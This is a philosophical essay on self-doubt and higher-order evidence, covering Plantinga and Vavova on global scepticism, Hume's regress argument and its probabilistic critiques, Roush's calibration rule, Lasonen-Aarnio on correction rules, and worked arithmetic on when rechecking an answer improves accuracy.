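Plantinga is better known for a different argument, which concerns naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He says that natural selection favours useful behaviour, and that false beliefs can produce useful behaviour too. He concludes that, given naturalism and evolution, the probability that our faculties are reliable is either impossible to estimate or fairly low (about 0.41 on his illustrative figures). He thinks a naturalist who sees this acquires a doubt of the same self-defeating kind. The question of how the loop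 ends does not depend on this argument, because the loop arises for anyone who has a reason to doubt their faculties, whether or not that reason comes from an account of human origins.

### Vavova on evidence of error

Step 1 of the loop goes from not knowing how reliable one's faculties are to giving up trust in them. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) defends a principle that doesn't require this. It says that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the evidence for it. Vavova rejects a stricter principle, which would also have people revise whenever they lack independent reason to think they are not mistaken. Plantinga's doubter lacks a reason to think their faculties reliable, but that isn't a reason to think them unreliable, so by Vavova's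 principle they need not revise anything.

The stricter principle would have severe consequences. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, points out that someone who set aside every belief would have no reasons left, so of course they could not find a reason to think their beliefs were true.

The sceptic might then look for evidence that people are wrong about everything. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, argues that nobody can get evidence of error in all of their beliefs at once. Evidence supports a conclusion only given other things one already takes for granted. Water drops on her office window could be evidence of rain, or evidence that the gardener is trying to flood her office, depending on what else she knows. Someone shown two sealed boxes cannot begin to judge how likely they are to contain the same sort of thing without knowing something about the contents.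 To judge that one's beliefs differ from the truth, one likewise needs some idea of what the truth is like.

One objection is that people can recognize a hopeless method without knowing the right answers. Suppose someone who knows nothing about American history picks the nineteenth president by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. They can tell that they are probably wrong, since the chance of being right is about 2%. Vavova replies that they know more than it seems, for example that no hidden force draws their hand to the right slip of paper, and that what happens in a hat doesn't determine who was president. Without such knowledge, they could not say that the method was random.

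If the total sceptic lets people keep some beliefs, they can use those to find and correct their errors, and his doubt is no longer global. If he lets them keep none, he cannot give them evidence of anything. He can still demand proof that they are not mistaken, but Vavova regards this as a separate challenge and doesn't try to answer it.

Schoenfield (2022) doubts that one can justify drawing the line where Vavova does. It is natural to think that people should give up a belief when they learn that they formed it in a dubious way, but not when someone merely reminds them that they could be wrong. Schoenfield argues that nobody can justify giving up beliefs in the first kind of case without becoming a global sceptic. In her view, deliberation that aims only at truth or accuracy cannot settle whether to abandon a belief that one could not regain from a position of doubt. If she is right, Vavova's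 principle may still be sensible to live by, but a concern for truth would not be enough to show that people should adopt it.

### A drug that impairs everything

Imaginary drugs are a good test of these views. In one of Vavova's cases, a philosopher may have eaten food laced with a drug that can cause false beliefs that no facts will change. He has good reason to worry, but he cannot tell which of his beliefs are false, and if they don't respond to facts, he may be unable to correct them. Vavova accepts that people sometimes get evidence of error that they cannot use.

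Plantinga, in *It's No Illusion!*, describes a worse drug, XX, which ruins perception, memory and reasoning in 95% of those who take it. The other 5% have a gene that protects them. A person who believes they have taken XX then seems to receive a phone call from their doctor saying they have the gene. Plantinga thinks the call should not restore their trust in their own mind, because if someone else, Sam, had taken XX and seemed to receive such a call, we would not conclude that his mind was sound.

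Plantinga's opponent in this exchange, William Talbott, thinks that a person can regain trust if their experiences and memories fit together. Plantinga answers that this hardly changes the odds, which stay at about 5%. Whether that is so depends on what the drug does. Let *s* be the share of affected people whose experiences would seem just as coherent, and suppose that those of unaffected people always do. Then

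P(unaffected | experiences seem coherent) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × *s*)

If *s* is 1, the probability is indeed 5%. If *s* is 0.01, it rises to 84%. In Talbott's version, the affected scientists behave as if they were seeing pink elephants and had forgotten their chemistry. Helen has also taken the drug, but she sees no elephants and still seems to know her chemistry. An observer who knew how XX works could treat this as good evidence that she has the gene.

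Helen is in a worse position than the observer. As Plantinga says, she relies on her memory of how the drug works, and she has taken the drug. She would also have to trust her arithmetic to use the formula. But the warning has the same problem, because her only grounds for thinking that XX ruins most minds, or that she took any, are memories she now has reason to doubt. If she sets them aside, she loses the warning along with the reassurance, which is the situation Vavova describes.

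Before she takes the drug, Helen can act sensibly on the warning. She still trusts her mind, so she can give a friend her car keys and agree to do as the friend says until the next day. Her doubt is local because it concerns only what she will think later.

Vavova's view has an odd consequence. If a drug impairs nine of Helen's ten faculties, she should be very cautious about relying on those nine. If a stronger drug impairs the tenth as well, the principle no longer requires her to revise any beliefs. Vavova accepts something similar about arguments meant to discredit our beliefs by explaining their origins: the more beliefs such an argument targets, the more likely it is to fail. But nobody watching Helen would trust her more because she had taken the stronger drug. She can no longer use the evidence of her impairment against herself, but it may still be good evidence for an observer.

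### Why an unstable doubt proves so little

Vavova stresses that she has blocked a doubt without vindicating the beliefs it threatened. Suppose Anna has excellent faculties, while Ben's have been distorted since birth in a way that never causes an obvious conflict. Each considers doubting everything, notices that this would undermine the reasons for the doubt, and gives it up. Ben is right to give it up, but his other beliefs are as false as before. The doubt would be unstable for either of them, so its instability doesn't help them find out whose faculties are good.

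A conclusion that undermines itself might even be a bad sign. Suppose Anna follows an argument as carefully as she can and concludes that her reasoning is unreliable. Either she is right, or careful reasoning has led her to a false conclusion. The formal system T2, which is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent, illustrates the second possibility. One false conclusion wouldn't make Anna unreliable, but she should not dismiss the argument just because its conclusion undermines itself. She has good reason to look for the faulty step.

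If she cannot find one, she may still be right to go on trusting her faculties because, as Foley and Wright argue, she has to rely on something and has no particular evidence that these faculties are failing her. Most people do have some such evidence, however, since they remember making mistakes. Hume thought that if people applied this evidence consistently, it would destroy all their beliefs.

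## Hume's argument that repeated self-doubt destroys every belief

Hume begins with mathematics, where people have the least reason to doubt themselves. He says that people make mistakes in applying the rules of mathematics, even though the rules themselves are infallible. Suppose a clerk adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1000 by hand and correctly gets 500,500. She could have made a mistake in any of the 999 additions. Even if her chance of getting each one right is 99.99%, her chance of getting them all right is only about 90%. Before she relies on the total, she should ask how often she has got such sums right in the past. Hume treats reason as a cause that naturally produces truth, though other causes sometimes interfere, so people can estimate its success rate from experience.

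Hume finds support in how careful people behave. A mathematician becomes more confident in a new proof each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his friends and then the whole learned world accept it. Merchants lay out their accounts to guard against errors because they don't trust the bookkeeper's skill alone. None of this would make sense if a calculation gave certainty straight away. Hume adds that even the shortest sums are only probable, because one can gradually shorten a long addition without finding a length at which probability turns into certainty. This is less convincing, since a clerk who might lose her place in a long column need not doubt that 2 and 3 make 5. But the rest of his argument requires only that a person can be less than certain of a correct calculation.

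### The regress

Applied to the clerk, the argument runs as follows:

1. She judges that the sum is 500,500.
2. She knows that she makes mistakes, so she has to correct this judgment with an estimate of her own reliability, say 95%.
3. She made that estimate with the same fallible mind, so she has to judge how likely it is to be accurate.
4. This new judgment is fallible too and calls for another, and so on without end.
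5. Each judgment in the series is only probable, so even a favourable one takes something away from her confidence in the sum.
6. Nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions, so in the end she has no confidence left.

Hume thinks the same applies to every belief, and that "all the rules of logic require a continual diminution" until belief is extinct. Few philosophers have admired the argument. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* notes that many important books on Hume ignore it, and Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020) take their title, *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, from the philosopher David Stove's verdict on the argument.

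Thomas Reid objected to the fifth step. He thought a favourable judgment about one's reliability should strengthen the first belief. If the clerk checks her records and finds that she has been right 97% of the time, not 95%, she has reason to be more confident of her total. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, considers this objection fair because Hume gives no argument for the fifth step.

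Millican suggests that Hume was thinking of cases where uncertainties compound. A message passed down a line of people arrives intact only if every person repeats it faithfully, so each extra person makes it less trustworthy. Hume discusses chains of historical testimony like this earlier in the *Treatise* and refers the reader forward to the regress. But when several independent witnesses report the same event, each extra witness usually makes it more probable, even if each is right only slightly more often than not. Hume needed to show that checking one's own judgment is like passing on a message rather than hearing another witness.

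### Multiplying the doubts

Several well-known philosophers, including Charles Sanders Peirce and W. V. Quine, have taken Hume to be multiplying probabilities. Let A be the claim that the sum is 500,500. Let B be the claim that A is at least 75% likely to be true, C the claim that B is at least 75% likely to be true, and so on. Then on the usual reconstruction

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B | C) × P(C | D) × …

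If every factor is 0.95, the clerk's credence falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and then to 0.86. It is about 0.60 after ten levels and about 0.08 after fifty, and it approaches zero as more levels are added.

Quine pointed out that a product of numbers below 1 need not approach zero. If the factors are 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and so on, so that each level leaves half as much doubt as the one before, the product never falls below about 0.58. But the doubts have to shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. If they are 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on, the product is 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × …, which approaches zero.

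This is a gap in Hume's reasoning, but perhaps not a serious one. The clerk has no reason to become rapidly more certain as her questions get more abstract. She knows a good deal about her record with sums, much less about her record in estimating her reliability, and almost nothing about how well she judges those estimates. If her doubt at each level never falls below some fixed amount, even a thousandth, the product still approaches zero. Peijnenburg and Atkinson therefore think that Quine's point is correct but does not address Hume's main mistake.

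The conclusion is not sceptical, which is one sign of a deeper mistake. A credence of zero in A is a credence of 1 that the sum is not 500,500. The clerk would end up certain that her answer was wrong, but that certainty is itself a belief, so the same argument should destroy it too. David Owen, a leading interpreter of Hume, therefore objects that multiplication turns Hume from a sceptic into a dogmatist who denies things.

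Millican avoids this consequence by reading Hume's zero differently. Hume often measures evidence by subtracting the cases against a claim from the cases for it. If *p* past cases favour the claim and *n* go against it, its probability on this scale is

(*p* − *n*) / (*p* + *n*)

Eight cases for and two against give 0.6, and five on each side give 0. Zero therefore means having no more reason to believe something than to disbelieve it, which would be 0.5 in modern probability. This scale fits Hume's talk of extinguished belief much better, but if we read him this way, it is a mistake to multiply modern probabilities and attribute the result to him.

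### What the product leaves out

Peijnenburg and Atkinson argue that the product is wrong even as a piece of probability theory, because it leaves out the chance that A is true although B is false. The clerk may be worse at sums than she thinks and still have this one right, or she may have made two slips that cancelled out. The correct formula has a second term for these cases:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not-B) × P(not-B)

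The credences in B, C and the rest also need a second term. The product therefore gives her credence in A only if each claim would certainly be false whenever the one above it was false. Multiplying fifty factors of 0.95 gives something closer to the chance that fifty separate judgments are all correct. That chance is small, but the sum can be 500,500 even if some of the judgments are wrong.

To see what difference the second term makes, suppose that each claim is 0.9 likely if the one above it is true and 0.5 likely if it is false. The clerk first takes B for granted, so her credence in A is 0.9. Then she begins to doubt B, but takes C for granted. Her credence in B falls to 0.9, and her credence in A becomes

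0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86

Next she doubts C but takes D for granted. Now C is at 0.9 and B at 0.86, so for A she gets

0.9 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.844

Her credence keeps falling, but by less each time. At the limit, one more level makes no difference, so the limit *x* must satisfy

*x* = 0.9*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*)

which gives *x* = 5/6, or about 0.83. After infinitely many doubts, the clerk is still fairly confident of her sum.

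Further doubts can even raise a credence. Suppose that the two conditional probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, and that she starts by giving the highest claim an even chance instead of taking it for granted. With one level, her credence in A is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. A second level raises it to 0.575 and a third to about 0.588, and the limit is 0.6. If she had started by taking the highest claim for granted, her credence would have fallen from 0.8 to the same limit, because the limit depends only on the two conditional probabilities.

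| Levels | Product of 0.95s | Both terms, 0.9 and 0.5 | Both terms, 0.8 and 0.3, from an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.844 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.833 | 0.600 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.833 | 0.600 |
| Limit | 0 | 5/6 | 3/5 |

In these examples, the effect of each further doubt shrinks toward zero. In the first one, the second level lowers the clerk's credence by 0.04, the third by 0.016 and the fourth by 0.0064. Each correction is 0.4 times the one before because 0.4 is the difference between 0.9 and 0.5, which measures how much the truth of one claim matters to the claim below it. By the tenth level, if the clerk switched from being certain that the highest claim was true to being certain that it was false, her credence in the sum would change by only about 0.0001.

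Peijnenburg and Atkinson suspect that Hume confused the shrinking influence of the doubts with a shrinking belief. Millican replies that this is hard to reconcile with the importance Hume gave the argument, since doubts that hardly matter would not have alarmed him. Both may be right, because Hume could have been alarmed by a conclusion he reached through a confusion.

### Where the conditional probabilities come from

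This correction depends on figures such as 0.9 and 0.5. The clerk might get the first ones from experience, by counting in old sums that someone has marked how often she was right when she thought herself reliable and how often she was right when she didn't. But she has never kept a record of her fifth-level judgments or of how they turned out. Millican objects that the formulas assume figures nobody has beyond the first few levels. The formulas also need a separate justification for using the same two figures at every level.

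The clerk can also doubt the figures. As long as she keeps 0.9 and 0.5 for the first step, no series of doubts about B can push her credence in A outside that range. But if she lowers the second figure to 0.1 at every level, the limit drops from 5/6 to 1/2, and if she lowers it to 0.01, the limit is about 0.09. So the correction doesn't guarantee that a self-doubter will stay confident.

It does show that doubt alone will not bring her to zero. If she isn't sure that 0.5 is the right figure for the first step, and thinks 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely whatever the truth about B, she should keep using 0.5, their average. She should lower it only if she has reason to think it is too high. To reach zero, she would have to be certain that every claim in the series is false whenever the one above it is false, and more doubt would not make her certain of that.

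Hume's task is easier on his own scale, where zero is an even chance, because he only has to bring the clerk's confidence down to 0.5. If the two figures are 0.95 and 0.05, the limit is exactly 0.5. These figures suit a yes-or-no message passed on by people who each reverse it one time in twenty. After enough of them, the message is worthless because it is as likely to be true as false. But the figures don't suit the clerk. They imply that if B is false, her answer is almost certainly wrong, yet B would also be false if her answer were only 70% likely to be right.

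The step-by-step fall in her credence is also odd. Each fall in the first example happens because she stops taking the highest claim for granted. If she had allowed for her fallibility from the start, her credence would have begun at 5/6 and stayed there as she went through the levels. She is counting the same doubt twice, like the person who was 99% sure of a claim and wanted to be modest as well.

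### Too high or too low

Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012) reach a similar conclusion in *Skepticism about Reasoning*. They argue that a doubt about one's reasoning, such as "I might be wrong", doesn't show which way to adjust one's confidence in the original belief. The clerk's confidence could be too high or too low. Unless she has some idea which, and by how much, she has no reason to change it.

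Their main reconstruction also uses both terms of the probability formula. In one example, someone is 0.9 confident of a claim. They then become only 0.8 confident that they reasoned well, and think that if they reasoned badly, the right confidence would be 0.6. Their new confidence is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.84

In another example, someone starts with 0.8 confidence in a belief, then becomes only 0.7 confident that they reasoned well. They think that if they made a mistake, it made them too cautious, and the right confidence would be 0.95. Their new confidence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.85, so doubting their reasoning has made them more confident in the belief.

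Hume's argument has particular trouble with doubts about doubts. Suppose the clerk lowers her confidence in the sum because she often makes slips, and then wonders whether she lowered it too much. If every doubt should weaken the judgment it is about, this second doubt should weaken her reason for lowering her confidence, and so restore some of that confidence. Hume says it lowers her confidence further. He would be right if she had reason to think she had lowered it too little, but he gives no such reason.

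Roush and colleagues also try a reconstruction that looks more favourable to Hume. Suppose a person is 95% sure that the probability of a claim lies between 0.80 and 0.85. On reflection, they doubt those limits too, so they widen the range, and then widen it again. If they continue, the range may eventually run from 0 to 1, leaving them with no idea how probable the claim is. This is arguably a better picture of extinguished belief than a credence of zero. But this outcome too depends on how much they widen the range each time. If they move each limit outwards by 0.05, then by half as much, and so on, the range never gets wider than 0.70 to 0.95. They might even find that they had been too cautious and should narrow it.

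Their last reconstruction uses Roush's rule of adjusting one's confidence to one's estimated reliability. Under this rule, the tired doctor would move from 90% to 70%. She can then ask how often she is right when she has reached 70% in this way, and adjust again. Each step gives her a new first-order credence, so she never has to think about an estimate of an estimate of an estimate. The result again depends on what she learns about her record, and with a steady supply of good evidence her credence should approach the true probability.

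The clerk's sum causes a difficulty for all these calculations because the clerk, like the volunteer with the drugged coffee, breaks the laws of probability by being less than certain of something that has to be true. Roush and colleagues mention two ways of reducing the difficulty. One could describe the claim in a way that hides its mathematical structure, so that the clerk can treat it like any other uncertain claim. Or one could accept the incoherence, since a bookmaker who knows no more mathematics than she does can't use it to take her money. They admit that neither idea is fully worked out. The difficulty doesn't help Hume, however, because the problems of direction and amount also arise for beliefs about the weather.

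### Whether reason requires the series at all

Most critics accept that the clerk must keep asking about her reliability and dispute only what happens when she does. Millican argues that she has no obligation to keep asking. He thinks philosophers have missed this because they seldom work through an example.

In his own example, he solves a quadratic equation, and someone offers to insure him against the $1,000 he will lose if his solution is wrong. If his records show that he solves such equations correctly 95% of the time, a fair price is $50. The offer therefore gives him a good reason to estimate his reliability. If he wanted only the solution, he would have no such reason and would check the algebra instead.

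He may then worry that 95% is the wrong figure. If so, he should recount the records. Estimating how good he is at estimating his reliability would help only in an unusual case. Suppose he has made many such estimates before, and later results showed that every one was three points too high. Then he should lower 95% to 92% and pay up to $80 for the insurance. But he has no reason to change his solution to the equation, which is still far more likely to be right than any other. At the next level up, he would have no records and could only guess.

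Ted Morris, who defends the regress, thinks stopping it is dogmatic. He argues that if the clerk ought to assess her sum, it is arbitrary to excuse her from assessing that assessment, unless assessments at that stage are infallible. Millican answers that people should take account of all the information they have, and that at the higher levels they have none. Whether more reflection improves judgment is a question of fact, and often it doesn't. A chess player who broods over past failures in the endgame may play the current one worse.

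Morris could reply that having no information about an estimate is itself a reason to be less sure of it. It is, but being less sure of an estimate is different from lowering it. Suppose the clerk puts her reliability at 95% and then realizes that she has no idea how good her estimates are. The true figure might be 90% or 99%, so she has a reason to be less sure of the 95%, which may matter if she later gets better evidence. She does not yet have a reason to doubt the sum more than she did before.

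Millican also argues that endless self-doubt is a very bad method by Hume's own standard, which is to judge reason by its record of successes and failures. A clerk with an excellent record who followed the regress to the end would give up all her answers, including the great majority that were right.

Hume may have come to agree. The regress does not appear in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), which recommends that people review their conclusions often, but not that they review their reviews. Millican suggests that Hume dropped the argument because he tried to illustrate it and couldn't. This fits the fact that the *Enquiry* has many more examples than the *Treatise*. But the *Enquiry* also leaves out several other topics from the *Treatise*, and Hume never explained the omission, so this remains a conjecture.

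### Belief as a feeling that fades

Owen and Don Garrett, another Hume scholar, think the mathematics is irrelevant. On Hume's theory, people believe something when their idea of it is especially lively and forceful, and the livelier the idea, the more confident they are. Owen and Garrett think he is describing how repeated reflection affects that liveliness. On their reading, the clerk's thought of 500,500 would lose its force until she was merely entertaining it, as she might any other number, but she would not conclude that her sum was false or unjustified. This reading gives "total extinction of belief" a natural sense and avoids the dogmatic conclusion that troubled Owen.

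*Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* develops the reading by going back to John Locke, who described reasoning as linking ideas in a chain and treated degrees of probability mainly as degrees of assurance, without assigning numbers to statements. Hume adopted much of this picture. He also says that an inference straight from an effect to its cause is more convincing than one that passes through another idea. When the clerk adds thoughts about her own reliability, she lengthens the chain between her evidence and her conclusion, so the conclusion strikes her with less force.

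Hume may well have pictured a fading belief this way. But he also says that reason obliges people to take each new step and that the rules of logic require the loss, so he isn't only describing what happens in their minds. Millican adds that such a description would be false, because most people feel no need to keep questioning their estimates, and their beliefs don't fade. Peijnenburg and Atkinson point out that a person can hold the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning with great confidence and force. The psychological reading therefore explains what Hume thought the clerk would lose without explaining why she ought to lose it.

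### How nature stops the regress

Hume knew that beliefs do not fade in this way, and he used the regress to explain how nature protects them. After the first or second correction, he says, the mind has to strain. Its ideas become faint, and reasoning that would change its opinion on an ordinary question has little effect. He compares this to a tragedy whose heroes are so witty that the audience has to work to follow them and is never moved. The clerk can likewise understand the argument about her fourth estimate, but following it takes so much effort that her confidence in the sum does not change.

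Hume concluded that belief in general must belong more to the feeling part of human nature than to the thinking part. If believing were purely a matter of reasoning, anyone who followed the regress would stop believing everything, yet people follow it, find no mistake in it, and carry on as before. As Millican notes, this inference works only if the regress really contains no mistake. If reason never required the clerk to give up her belief in her sum, her keeping it doesn't show that feeling has overruled her reason. Hume may be right about belief for other reasons, but he can't establish his conclusion with a faulty argument.

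In the *Treatise*, though, he still thought the argument was sound, and it troubled him that only a "seemingly trivial" limit on human attention saved people from it. He could not recommend that limit as a rule, because someone who refused to follow any long or difficult reasoning would have to give up science and philosophy, including the reasoning that had led Hume to the problem. But he believed that accepting all such reasoning would leave a person with no beliefs. He saw no principle for choosing between the two, and thought it fortunate that people do not have to choose, since they naturally tire of the regress after a step or two and go back to judging as they did before.

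## When it is rational to stop checking

Hume relied on fatigue to end the series of doubts and saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Roush (2009) proposes one in *Second-Guessing*. She gives a rule for correcting one's confidence based on one's record, and argues that it also shows when to leave that confidence unchanged.

### Roush's rule

The rule is to move one's confidence to the rate at which one is right when one is that confident. It uses the calibration curve, which gives the chance *y* that a claim *q* is true when a person believes it to degree *x*:

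P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

In words, if she believes q to degree *x*, and claims like q that she believes to that degree are true with probability *y*, then her credence in q should be *y*.

Roush derives this from the assumption that credences should obey the laws of probability and from David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires people to match their credence in a claim to what they take its objective chance to be. For example, someone who knows that a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time should be 70% confident of heads. The person in the formula knows that her credence in q is *x*, and that at credence *x* the chance of q is *y*. She can therefore conclude that the chance of q is *y*, and the Principal Principle then requires her credence in q to be *y*.

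Suppose a witness picks the third man in a line-up and is 90% sure of him, but in cases like hers, witnesses who were 90% sure were right 70% of the time. She should lower her credence to 0.7. This correction still uses what she saw, because what she saw made her 90% sure, and her initial confidence determines which accuracy rate applies. If she had been only 60% sure, a different rate would have applied, and the correction might have been smaller or might have raised her credence.

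Before she makes the correction, the witness is 90% sure and also fairly confident that people who are this sure are right only 70% of the time. The self-respect principle seemed to rule out this kind of state. On Roush's account, it is coherent as long as the witness is slightly unsure of either her own credence or the curve, because the curve describes how often people are right and is not another of her opinions about the suspect. But the state conflicts with the Principal Principle, so she cannot reasonably stay in it. Her doubt therefore gives her a reason to revise, a reason that Roush thought was missing from Egan and Elga's story of the forgetful teacher.

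The rule's result is only as accurate as the figure she puts into it. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that when police test witnesses properly, identifications made with high confidence at the first attempt are surprisingly accurate. Unfair line-ups seriously reduce the accuracy of even very confident identifications. So a witness who has only read that eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident doesn't yet know whether to lower her own confidence, or by how much. If the police ran a fair line-up and she was sure straight away, cutting her confidence to 70% could be a mistake.

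A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows a limit of all such rules. Anton and Ana reason from the same evidence to opposite conclusions, Anton correctly and Ana incorrectly. Both then learn that people in their condition get such questions right 60% of the time. On a simple version of the calibration rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, which seems to give Anton no credit for having reasoned well. Another version would have both be 60% confident in Anton's conclusion, because the evidence supports it. But Ana doesn't know that, so she couldn't follow the rule. Roush's rule starts from each person's own confidence, so Ana can follow it, though she will still favour the wrong conclusion. Recalibrating improves her confidence, but she has to go back over the evidence to improve her answer.

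### Correcting the same mistake twice

After lowering her confidence from 90% to 70%, the witness might wonder whether to look up 70% on the curve as well. If witnesses who are 70% sure are right 60% of the time, and those who are 60% sure are right 55% of the time, repeating the correction would lower her confidence to 60% and then to 55%.

Only the first correction was right. The figure for 70% comes from witnesses whose first, uncorrected impression left them 70% sure, but hers left her 90% sure. Witnesses who start at 90% are right 70% of the time, which is the credence she now has. She should lower it again only if she has evidence that people are still overconfident after they have corrected themselves. Without evidence about how accurate people are after correcting themselves, she has no reason to raise or lower it.

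The Brier score, which measures inaccuracy, shows the cost of going on. For a large group of witnesses like her, 70% of whom are right, the scores are:

| Credence | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0.90, before any correction | 0.250 |
| 0.70, after one correction | 0.210 |
| 0.60, after two | 0.220 |
| 0.55, after three | 0.233 |
| 0.50, if she gives up judging | 0.250 |

A witness who doubts herself all the way down to 50% ends up exactly as inaccurate as one who never doubted herself at all.

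One mistake a chronic self-doubter makes is to allow for a real weakness and then treat the same weakness as a fresh reason to doubt the result. Another is to assume that corrections always lower confidence. Under Roush's rule, a doctor who is right 95% of the time but never more than 70% sure should raise her confidence to 95%. If she keeps lowering it because she knows that doctors are fallible, she is ignoring her own record.

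### Where correction rules run out

Someone short of oxygen might misremember their record or apply the rule to the wrong figure. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that every rule for correcting errors has this weakness, and that this is a problem for the view that evidence of a flaw in one's thinking must always change what one ought to believe.

One of her examples is a climber in the Himalayas who is about to abseil down a long pitch. The climber has checked the anchor, the length of the pitch and the threading of the rope several times. Then, like the pilot, she gets evidence that she may have mild hypoxia. Most philosophers who discuss such cases think she should now be less sure of her preparations, even if she made no mistake.

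Lasonen-Aarnio asks which rule requires the climber to suspend judgment. If she reasoned by correct rules from what she knew, those rules still support her conclusion, because the news about hypoxia doesn't change the length of the rope or make a valid inference invalid. If she ought to suspend judgment, some other correct rule must require it, and that rule conflicts with the ones she used.

Each exception added to the first rule leaves room for another. "Believe what you seem to see" could become "Believe what you seem to see, unless you have evidence that you are misapplying this rule." But a person can also have evidence that they are misapplying the amended rule, or that it is a bad one. One could instead suppose that a single complete rule, which philosophers call an Über-rule, gives the right response to every possible situation. Lasonen-Aarnio imagines someone reading this rule off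 a chart while a trustworthy oracle tells them that the entry for their present situation is wrong. A defender could leave such entries blank. Even so, probably nobody could write the rule down in a finite form, so it would be of little use as a guide.

Another option is to rank the rules, so that the rule about hypoxia overrides the rules of inference. But the climber might then get evidence that the ranking is mistaken, or that she is applying it wrongly, and she would need a further rule about rankings. This series either never ends or ends in a rule that no evidence could count against, which is the Über-rule again.

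The remaining option is to accept that the climber is in a dilemma and will break some correct rule whatever she does. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that people who want the climber to take the warning seriously also think doubting is the better choice. To explain why, they need to rank the rules after all.

Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when the person has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. If the climber reasoned correctly, it may still be rational for her to believe that her anchor is sound. Lasonen-Aarnio adds that a climber who ignored the warning would deserve criticism, because being disposed to ignore such warnings is bad for someone who wants knowledge. Lasonen-Aarnio also rejects the idea behind Elga's argument about magazines. She says that recommending that someone believe a rule is flawed is different from recommending that they stop following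 it.

She makes a strong case that no usable set of rules covers every way people can go wrong. Her argument would force the climber into a regress only if the climber had to make sure she was applying a rule correctly before she could reasonably apply it. Alston's distinction between relying on something and having a justified belief about it suggests that she doesn't. She can ask her partner to check the anchor and rely on her own hearing for the answer. If she learns that the wind is distorting his voice, she has a reason to ask him to repeat it. Until then, she doesn't need another rule just because she might mishear him.

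Lasonen-Aarnio herself points out that evidence becomes weaker as it becomes more remote, so evidence that one may have evidence of a mistake need not make the mistake likely. An actual climber might have a warning about her reasoning, and occasionally a reason to question the warning, but she will hardly ever have evidence at the fifth or sixth level. The hierarchy of rules may be endless in theory, but any given person will have evidence relevant to only a few of its levels.

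At some point, people have to use judgment that no further rule protects. A better rule would not help a climber who was too confused to understand a warning, but a partner who refused to let her start down might.

### What a check is worth

A check that sometimes fails can still be worth making, and simple arithmetic shows when. Imagine someone whose answers are right with probability 0.9. She goes over each one again. Her check flags 60% of her errors, and she manages to repair half of those. The gain is

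0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03

so she is now right 93% of the time, provided that the check never damages a correct answer.

People do sometimes talk themselves out of correct answers. If she overturns 10% of hers, she loses 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and her accuracy falls to 0.84. She would have done better not to check at all. If she overturns only 2%, she loses 0.018 and ends up at 0.912, a small improvement. She breaks even when the loss equals the gain:

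0.03 / 0.9 ≈ 3.3%

In general, let *p* be her accuracy before the check, *f* the share of errors it flags, *r* the share of flagged errors she repairs, and *o* the share of right answers she overturns. Checking improves her accuracy if

(1 − *p*) × *f* × *r* > *p* × *o*

The better she already is, the fewer errors there are to find and the more right answers there are to spoil. With the same ability to find and repair errors, the rate of overturned answers that she can afford falls steeply:

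| Accuracy before checking | Break-even rate of overturning right answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 12.9% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

A beginner can therefore use a clumsy check that would make an expert's judgments worse. The same trade-off applies when language models recheck their own answers.

Checks also take time, so a gain in accuracy may not be enough to justify one. If a wrong answer would cost her $1,000, a check that raises her accuracy from 0.9 to 0.912 saves $12 on average. She should do the check if it takes a minute, but perhaps not if it takes an afternoon.

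The example also shows why doubting an answer and changing it are different decisions. The bad check overturns 10% of right answers if she changes every answer she flags. Out of 1,000 answers, she flags 60 that were wrong and 90 that were right, so 60% of the flagged answers were right before she changed them. Afterward, only the 30 she repaired are right, which is 20% of the 150. She should instead lower her confidence in a flagged answer from 90% to 60% and keep the answer. Her overall accuracy would stay at 90%, and she would know much better which answers to get a second opinion on, because the answers she didn't flag would be right about 95% of the time.

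With the better check, her flags are more often correct. She flags 60 wrong answers and 18 right ones, so only 23% of the flagged answers were originally right. Her replacements are right 38% of the time, so replacing the flagged answers is better than leaving them as they were.

### Checking a second time

Two checks do not necessarily help more than one. After the better check, 912 of the 1,000 answers are right and 88 are wrong. Of the wrong answers, 40 are errors she never noticed, 30 are errors she noticed but replaced with a different wrong answer, and 18 were right before she changed them.

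A colleague now checks all 1,000 answers. The colleague has the same rates of success and failure but different habits of thought, so an error missed in the first check is no more likely to be missed in the second. The colleague corrects 30% of the 88 errors, or about 26, and wrongly changes 2% of the 912 right answers, or about 18. That leaves about 920 right answers, a gain of 8, compared with 12 from the first check.

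The result is worse if she does the second check herself. She probably missed the 40 errors for a reason. If she misread the question, for example, she will tend to read it the same way again. Suppose she misses all 40 again and does as well as before on the other 48. She repairs about 14 errors but still spoils about 18 right answers, so the total falls to about 908. The total might not fall, because she may also tend to pass the right answers she passed before. But if her second check copied the first in every respect, it would approve everything the first had approved and find nothing new.

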